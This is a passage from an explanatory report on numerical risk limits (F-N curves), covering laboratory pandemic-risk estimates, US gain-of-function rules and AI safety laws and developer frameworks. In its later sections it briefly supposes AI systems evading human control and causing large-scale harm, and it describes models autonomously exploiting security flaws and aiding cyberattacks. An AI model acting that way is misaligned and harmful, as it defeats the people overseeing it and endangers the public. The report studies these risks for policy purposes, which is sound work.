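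Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, put numbers on that fear in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied three quantities:

- **Infections in the laboratory.** American records showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment sites, or about 1 in 500 a year for each laboratory.
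- **Spread.** They took the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak as 5 to 60 per cent.
- **Deaths.** They estimated that the resulting pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

The estimated chance of a pandemic is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory does the work. At 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths are between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year, and the lower figure would fall to 200 if the chance were 1 in 10,000.

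Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an average over other laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff worked behind additional barriers and were vaccinated, and an infected worker could be treated and isolated. After allowing for such precautions, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That frequency is between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

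Much of the gap comes from the rate of infection. Fouchier had good reason to question the American records, because none of the infections in them involved a virus. Hong Kong's highest court allowed a similar adjustment for the fuel depot. But the size of the reduction also needs evidence, and a few decades without an infection at one laboratory can't show that its rate is thousands of times below average.

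The rest depends on whether the precautions would fail separately. In 2014 a US government laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where staff handled it without knowing it contained H5N1. Workers who don't know which virus they have may skip several precautions at once.

They also disagreed about what would happen after an escape. A virus that spreads between ferrets may spread poorly between people, or kill a smaller share of those it infects than H5N1 has. But research has probably led to global spread once. The influenza virus that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

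More accident reports have appeared since, but they don't establish the rate. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*. They found that deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, whereas outbreaks depended more on how the work was done and on local circumstances. This supports Fouchier's view that laboratories differ. But estimating how often the best laboratories fail would also require a count of the years they worked safely and the accidents they never reported.

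Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate seems the better starting point, because it begins with observed infections. Good precautions might justify lowering it by a factor of ten or a hundred. A reduction by a factor of several million rests almost entirely on assumptions about independence, as General Electric's reactor estimate did.

### The Gryphon assessment

The American government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess it. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. "Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger ability.

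Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with unaltered ones instead of calculating how often a pandemic would occur, because it considered the data on human error in laboratories too poor for confident absolute estimates. If the same staff handle both viruses in the same rooms, much of the uncertainty about their mistakes cancels out, so a comparison avoids part of the dispute over infection rates. Gryphon found that only some kinds of alteration would add much to the risk of a pandemic.

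But a limit line requires an absolute frequency, and a regulator who knows only that one experiment is ten times riskier than another can't judge whether either is acceptable. In a 2017 paper on biosecurity and existential risk, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie took from Gryphon's work a yearly chance between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 that an accident in such research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. Because that range covers the whole country, it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's if more than a few laboratories do the work, but it is far above Fouchier's.

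Gryphon described the benefits, mainly for vaccines and for monitoring viruses in nature, but did not estimate how many lives they would save. Officials therefore had no figure for the total benefit to compare with the risk. They ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals case by case.

### The rules in 2026

No government appears to have set a numerical limit on the risk of research starting a pandemic. HSE has a societal risk limit for industrial sites, but it does not apply one to the high-containment laboratories it inspects in Britain. The UK government's risk register entry *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen* refers to strict containment and safety requirements instead.

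In May 2025, a US executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until agencies had new rules. That June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, issued instructions on ending or suspending projects (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The US government issued the new rules on 20 July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy.

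The policy bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, or recreating an extinct one. A new independent board reviews projects that might fall under the ban and may recommend funding only if the work would stay outside it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

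The policy's severity threshold, "significant negative societal consequences", has no number attached. One of its examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which a bad influenza season can cause. Serious economic losses in farming could also qualify, even if nobody died. The policy sets no frequency either. When researchers judge whether an experiment has the potential to produce one of the seven outcomes, they can ignore results that experts consider technically possible but "highly unlikely". An F-N assessment would include those results if they could kill enough people.

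Within the banned category, the policy resembles Hong Kong's vertical line, because no safety record would make the work acceptable. This helps when experts disagree about the frequency by a factor of millions, because officials can apply the ban without deciding who is right. But they still have to decide which experiments belong in the category, and this is difficult. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article republished on a Chinese news site. The article quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

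The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and an officer of the society said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, gave mid-November 2026 as the ban's planned start. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The ban does not cover privately funded research unless Congress or regulators extend it.

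NIH has separately proposed a biosafety policy for all biological hazards, to replace guidelines first written nearly 50 years ago for research on recombinant DNA. NIH invited responses to the draft until 19 October (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The policy would strengthen the committees that oversee safety at each institution and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### One laboratory against the British line

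If a regulator did apply the extended British line to a laboratory, as if it were a single industrial site, the estimates from 2014 and 2015 would compare with it as follows:

| Deaths in the pandemic | British line | Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate | Fouchier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 in 200 million a year | 20,000 to 200,000 times too frequent | 165 times below the line |
| 1.4 billion | 1 in 140 billion a year | 14 million to 140 million times too frequent | 4 times too frequent |

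On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, no plausible improvement would bring the laboratory within the limit. If one worker were infected every 500 years, the chance of that infection starting a pandemic with 2 million deaths would have to be below 1 in 400,000, but they estimate it at 5 per cent or more. On Fouchier's figures, the laboratory is within the limit for any pandemic with up to 330 million deaths.

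Accident records could never show that a laboratory met the limit. By the 10 per cent test used earlier for human survival, laboratories would need about 460 million years of combined work without a pandemic to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 200 million a year. The case would have to rest on calculation, so the chance of an error matters, as it did for colliders. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and that the true risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, the low end of the other estimate. This possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, 20 times the limit for 2 million deaths. If 100 laboratories had to share the limit, because each could infect the same global population, this risk would be 2,000 times each laboratory's share.

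A limit line also leaves out the possible benefits of the research. The Ginkgo average for natural pandemics is 2.5 million deaths a year. At 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, each year of work would have to prevent about 1 in 1,250 of one year's expected pandemic deaths to break even. That is demanding for one laboratory, though a discovery that sped up vaccines might achieve it. At 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, each year of work would have to prevent more than half of one year's expected pandemic deaths. At Fouchier's frequency, even a pandemic with 1.4 billion deaths adds only about 0.04 expected deaths a year, so almost any medical benefit would be enough. Regulators who compared risks and benefits instead of using a limit line would therefore still face the same dispute about how often a laboratory accident would start a pandemic.

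## What do AI rules say about how many deaths are too many?

California's AI law, and New York's from January 2027, define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law limits how often such an incident may happen. The US policy on dangerous pathogen research also has a severity threshold, but it doesn't give a number.

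### Fifty deaths and no frequency

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. An earlier draft, analysed by a committee of the California Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

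New York adopted the same definition when it amended its own AI law. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people. The bill also banned companies from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of harm on that scale, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the ban.

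The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for such models. The framework uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a much higher threshold.

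The table adds the British anchor point for industrial sites, which happens to be at almost the same number of deaths:

| Rule | Deaths or damage | Permitted frequency | Frequency counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | None given | Not applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | None given | Not applicable |
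| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead, or $1 billion | None given | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None given | Not applicable |
| HSE, industrial sites | 50 or more dead | 1 in 5,000 a year | One site |

The AI rules set a threshold number of deaths, which is a point on the horizontal axis of an F-N chart, but they give no frequency or slope, so they don't set a limit line. Under these rules, an incident that would kill 60 people and one that would kill 5 billion are both catastrophic risks, and the developer has the same legal duties for each. Britain's nuclear target also has no maximum death toll, but it includes a frequency.

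The definition gives no probability, only the word "material", which one lawyer might read as a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and another as 1 in a million. Even an agreed figure would not be enough, because expected deaths also depend on how many people the incident would kill. If regulators decided that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 was material, whatever the number of deaths, a developer just below that level could be responsible for about 0.006 expected deaths a year from an incident that would kill 60 people, or about 500,000 a year from one that would kill 5 billion.

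The casualty threshold also applies only to a "single incident". If a model contributed to 200 attacks in a year, each of which killed 40 people and injured nobody else, the total would be 8,000 deaths, but no attack would reach the threshold. An F-N chart would show those attacks as a very high frequency at 40 deaths.

### What the laws use the threshold for

New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk and explains what it will do when a model reaches one. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't require a company to keep the risk below a particular level.

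This arrangement may discourage companies from adopting a numerical limit. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in a million could face a penalty if investigators estimated a higher chance. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the state would have much more trouble proving a violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's general approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policy, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose information that governments can check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

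A severity threshold without a frequency is reasonable for gathering evidence, because investigators can count the deaths after an incident without knowing how likely it was. New York's reporting duty also applies well below 50 deaths. A developer must report within 72 hours if it loses control of a model and one person is injured, and from 2028 the state will publish yearly summaries of the incidents. These records could eventually help researchers estimate how often small failures happen. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to judge incidents that haven't happened, so it needs some idea of how unlikely they should be.

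### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly make that decision with capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, and a model that reaches it needs additional safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI writes that a new threat of this kind could cause millions of deaths. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

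Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. This is less strict than Hong Kong's vertical line, because the halt ends once the safeguards are ready. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. By then the company was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

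OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a group of senior staff judges whether they do. The critical forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is fair, because two members of the group could agree on every test result and still disagree about the release if one would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of thousands of deaths and the other only 1 in a million.

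Developers can test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a large practical advantage. They can find out whether the model can help a novice without estimating how many terrorists will try to use it. The Dutch "attention areas" around chemical plants have the same advantage.

The disadvantage is that the danger also depends on things outside the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the number of malicious users, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If 100 such requests arrive in a year, one gets through. If 10,000 arrive, 100 get through, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

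The total risk also depends on the number of models. Suppose one model at a certain level has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If 20 companies each release a model like it, and each adds a separate risk of the same size, the combined chance is about 1 in 500 and the expected deaths rise to 2,000 a year. Each company has tested its own model correctly and reached the same result, but nobody is responsible for the combined risk.

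Capability thresholds can also be too strict, because a model might be able to explain an attack that almost nobody has the equipment or the wish to carry out. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was then planning to consider likelihood too.

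### Marginal risk

Terrorists could try to make biological weapons before chatbots existed, so it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for all of that risk. Marginal risk is the part that a new model adds. Koessler and colleagues think it is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that analysts state the increase as a number of deaths or a change in probability, not as a percentage increase. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

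The difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the model with. It could be a world without AI, or today's world, which already includes every competitor's model. If it is today's world, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 10,000, and developers may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than 10 per cent. After 24 releases, each at the limit, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, nearly ten times higher, even though every release met the rule. A limit on the absolute increase slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. If each release may add 1 in 100,000, the chance after 24 releases is about 1 in 2,900.

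Marginal risk can be zero for every company while the total is high. If three companies sell models that give terrorists the same help, withdrawing one would not reduce the risk, because the terrorists could use the other two. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk. Koessler and colleagues raise the related worry that if companies include competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

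OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this problem. Its High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so newer AI models can't raise the baseline. But another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

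These conditions would stop OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but would still let it weaken them each time the least careful company lowered its own. The clause also depends on the phrase "meaningfully increase", which the framework does not quantify.

The New York law is stricter on this point. It doesn't hold a developer responsible for information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere, but the other source can't be a foundation model, the broad category of AI that includes chatbots. At least for information, the law's baseline in effect excludes competing AI models, so a company can excuse its model's answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.

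### Would a numerical limit be better?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote the most detailed case for using estimates of risk. They call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a "risk threshold". An F-N limit line is one example.

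Their main argument for such a limit is that it applies to the harm itself. A company that relies on capability thresholds may test for the wrong capability, and so restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let the company compare the risks of biological attacks and cyberattacks, and spend its safety budget where it would save the most lives. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept far more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing.

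A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company that has spent heavily on a model to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If a regulator sets only the limit, companies can find the cheapest safeguards that meet it, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and engineers don't fully understand why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists. A company that had to meet a strict limit would have a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it could probably find an expert to support one.

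To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several assessors, none of whom would know the final result. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate the chance that the attacker forms a workable plan, and others could estimate the chances of acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. This should reduce deliberate bias, but it can magnify honest errors. If each of the five assessors gives half the true probability, the final estimate is 32 times too low. Multiplying the five figures also requires care because, as with the chlorine plant's tank and water curtain, they may not be independent. An attacker skilled enough to succeed at one stage is more likely to succeed at the next.

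An AI developer who wanted to copy another industry's limit could choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths, in which the frequencies that regulators considered acceptable ranged from 1 in a million a year for dangerous goods in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

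The alternative is to weigh deaths against benefits. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per death and applied that ratio to ships, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model produced it.

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide which events count. A one-year limit suits company planning, but it would not cover a weapon that takes three years to build. The risks allowed under separate limits for different dangers also add up. American regulators once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. An AI company with separate limits for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise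 need to add them to know the total risk it allows.

Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should not yet make decisions by a numerical limit alone. They recommended using one to help choose the capability thresholds that would trigger safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use numerical goals to help decide what equipment to require.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit on the risk one model may add is the British line at 1,000 deaths, which allows 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that 20 people a year would use the model to attempt an attack on that scale, and that without safeguards it would raise each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is then 1 in 500 a year, 200 times the limit, so the safeguards must stop all but 1 in 200 of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded because of the model. This gives "sufficiently minimize"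 a definite meaning, and testers can check whether the safeguards achieve it.

If 200 people a year would try, however, the safeguards must stop all but 1 in 2,000. How reliable the safeguards must be therefore depends directly on a guess about the number of attackers. This is a good reason to treat the result as advice, as Koessler and colleagues did, but a weaker reason to have no number at all, because a company that releases the model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes one down. A written estimate at least lets outsiders see which guess matters most and argue about it.

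### Estimates without a published limit

According to its governance framework, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards. This works like a limit line, but the framework's section on accepting risk gives no figure for what is acceptable. It refers to capability tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence.

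In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI also asked the US Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules. Such rules would be easier to enforce than a limit on risk, since an inspector could repeat a company's tests. But like OpenAI's own thresholds, they would not account for the total risk from all the models in use unless some public body also added it up.

Researchers have not settled the matter either. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list unresolved problems at each stage of risk management, including choosing criteria for acceptable risk, estimating likelihood, and deciding whether a risk meets the criteria. Some of these problems need more science, while others arise because companies have not put into practice what experts already agree on. The researchers also argue that new AI safety practices often fit poorly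 with established risk management and may undermine it. They deliberately propose no solutions, so regulators can't get a number from the review.

Most recently, AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of frontier model training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected behaviour can emerge each time models become more capable.

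OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. When its staff use a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it guards against both misuse by customers and harmful behaviour by the model itself. These protections can lower the risk, but a safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". American regulators accept a failure that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely no more than once in a billion flight-hours, so an engineer knows what the evidence has to show. A frontier developer could set the limit for catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in a billion a year, and the second limit would need far stronger evidence.

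## Could an F-N curve be drawn for AI?

A developer that adopted a numerical limit for catastrophe would need an F-N curve to compare with it. Drawing the curve for the invented chlorine plant required a list of accidents, a frequency and a death toll for each, and a plant that would be much the same next year. These requirements are all hard to meet for AI.

### An incomplete list

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can inspect frontier AI the way an engineer can walk around a chlorine plant and note what might break. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Drug regulators mostly deal with harms they already understand, such as liver damage, and only need to find out how often a new drug causes them. With AI, many of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has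 thought of.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a steady rate and the size of each loss comes from the same distribution. An F-N curve can be written in the same form:

F(N) = λ × P(N)

Here λ is the number of catastrophes a year and P(N) is the share of them that kill at least N people. If a catastrophe happened every 50 years on average and 1 in 200 killed at least a million people, F(1 million) would be 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst who has missed half the kinds of catastrophe will get λ wrong, and probably P(N) too, since the missing kinds may be the deadliest.

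Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack had happened. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write equally detailed scenarios for AI, and separate underwriters to estimate the frequency and losses of each. Repeating the exercise would lengthen the list of scenarios, but nobody could know when it was complete. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

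An F-N curve drawn from an incomplete list of scenarios can still show that AI exceeds a limit, but not that it meets one. Adding a missing scenario cannot lower F(N), so if the frequencies of the listed scenarios are right, the true curve is at or above the one drawn.

### No record, and a system that keeps changing

There is no record of a single AI accident, or an attack that depended on AI, that killed thousands of people. But chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. By the 10 per cent test used earlier for humanity's survival, four years without such an event rules out only a yearly chance above 44 per cent, which is far higher than the 1 in 100,000 a year that the British line allows at 1,000 deaths.

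Nuclear engineers in the 1970s had no record of major accidents either, so they calculated the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like these. Its behaviour comes from training and changes with retraining, and the model may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

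Capabilities can also change within months. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected results from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps to complete:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
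| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

(GPT-4o's average comes from runs with a tenth of the computing budget.)

An assessor working in February 2026 might have put the chance of a complete attack near zero. Two months later it was about 60 per cent for the best model. The February result was weak evidence of a near-zero chance, because a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will still fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. The success rate also rose with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off, so any figure for a model depends on the budget it is given. An estimate for next year would have to cover models that nobody has built yet.

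### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, and a faulty update can reach all of them at once, whereas pharmacists in different hospitals make different mistakes on different days.

As an invented example, 10,000 hospitals use the same model to set drug doses. Each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 20 patients. The curve depends on how many of these failures have a shared cause:

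| Cause of failures | 20 or more deaths | 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | About once a year | Practically never |
| 1 in 100 shared by every copy | About once a year | Once in a million years |
| All shared by every copy | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

Expected deaths are 20 a year in every row, and testing one copy would give the same failure rate in each. The difference shows only at the right-hand end of the curve, as it did with the dams in Henan. If 1 failure in 100 has a shared cause, an accident with 200,000 deaths is 20 times more frequent than the extended British line allows.

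Wisakanto and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a diagnostic system is biased against one group of patients and the harm spreads as other health providers adopt similar models. They think the most important gap in measuring uncertainty is in methods for modelling such correlated failures, because current approaches often cover one system at a time.

### A danger that may come only once

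Chemical accidents can recur, so a yearly frequency describes them well. Koessler and colleagues mention a more speculative danger, that AI systems might someday evade human control and cause large-scale harm on their own. Most of that risk might fall in a short period when systems first become capable of this.

A forecast for such an event is usually a total probability, P, over a number of years, T. It converts to a constant yearly chance like this:

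yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 1 per cent chance over 100 years becomes 1 in 9,950 a year. When P is small, dividing it by T gives almost the same answer, in this case 1 in 10,000.

The conversion loses the timing. If the whole 1 per cent fell within five years, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 500 during those years and zero in the other 95. An official relying on the average would underestimate the danger twentyfold during those five years and keep guarding against it after it had passed. The average also leaves out what people could learn by surviving. At a constant rate, about half of the original risk would remain halfway through the century, even if the transition had already ended safely and no risk was left.

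The result also depends on T, which the analyst chooses. The same 1 per cent spread over 8 billion years would meet the extended British line. For the Brookhaven collider, Kent avoided this problem by limiting the chance of disaster over the machine's whole life. The equivalent for a one-time AI transition is to limit the total probability of disaster. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance means 80 million expected deaths, whenever the transition comes.

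### Probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's method to AI and put it into a workbook. Assessors consider each feature of a system, such as a capability or a tool it can use. They ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be, and trace the steps from the system to the harm. In a simple chain, there might be a 50 per cent chance that the capability exists, a 2 per cent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 1 per cent chance that the misuse causes the harm. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of the harm.

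Assessors then place the scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, because exact figures would suggest more precision than they have. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, but the scale jumps from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion. That gap matters for an extended limit line. With a one-year assessment period, the British line compares with the bands as follows:

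| Deaths, at least | Extended British line | Likelihood band it falls in |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3.5 million | 1 in 350 million | None |
| 500 million | 1 in 50 billion | None |

The workbook therefore has no place to record a scenario that would kill 500 million people and only just meet the line.

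The workbook's report card isn't an F-N curve either, because it shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding their frequencies. It gets these levels by converting each pair of bands to a number from 0 to 9. For example, if thirty scenarios each had a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of killing at least 40,000 people, each would get level 4, and the report card would show level 4 for the group. If the scenarios don't overlap, their combined chance is between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000, which would be level 5 or 6.

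The workbook counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, so an analyst could draw a crude curve by adding up these counts, starting with the most severe. Missing scenarios would make the curve too low, but it could also be too high because the method keeps the highest estimates when assessors still disagree after discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the results to be imprecise and perhaps not perfectly reproducible. The workbook was in its first user tests when they described it.

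### Models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team first estimated these values for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test problems of a given difficulty.

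For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For the other eight, the team used a language model that played five different experts.

In the models, the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and reduced it in the other two. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which artificially lowered the averages.

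Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, and the humans estimated a much larger increase in risk, in some cases by more than ten times. The two groups nearly agreed on the probabilities. They disagreed mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying several such factors widened the gap.

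The results are in dollars of expected damage per year, which can't be turned into an F-N curve. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that each cost $1 million, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The range of values the models produce shows how unsure the experts are about the average, not how the sizes of attacks vary. Murray and colleagues say that modelling rare disasters separately would probably improve the estimates, and that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given level of harm, which an F-N curve would show. For now, they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

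Anterola and colleagues estimated the added damage if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and concluded that the model would add $67.9 billion. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they left out any help AI gives defenders.

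About 73 per cent of the added damage comes from common attacks such as phishing. If better defences cancelled all of that, $18.25 billion would remain. Within the model, then, the finding that public access would add more than $1 billion a year is fairly robust, although the exact total is not. But the total is a yearly sum over many small attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the $1 billion single-incident threshold in California's law.

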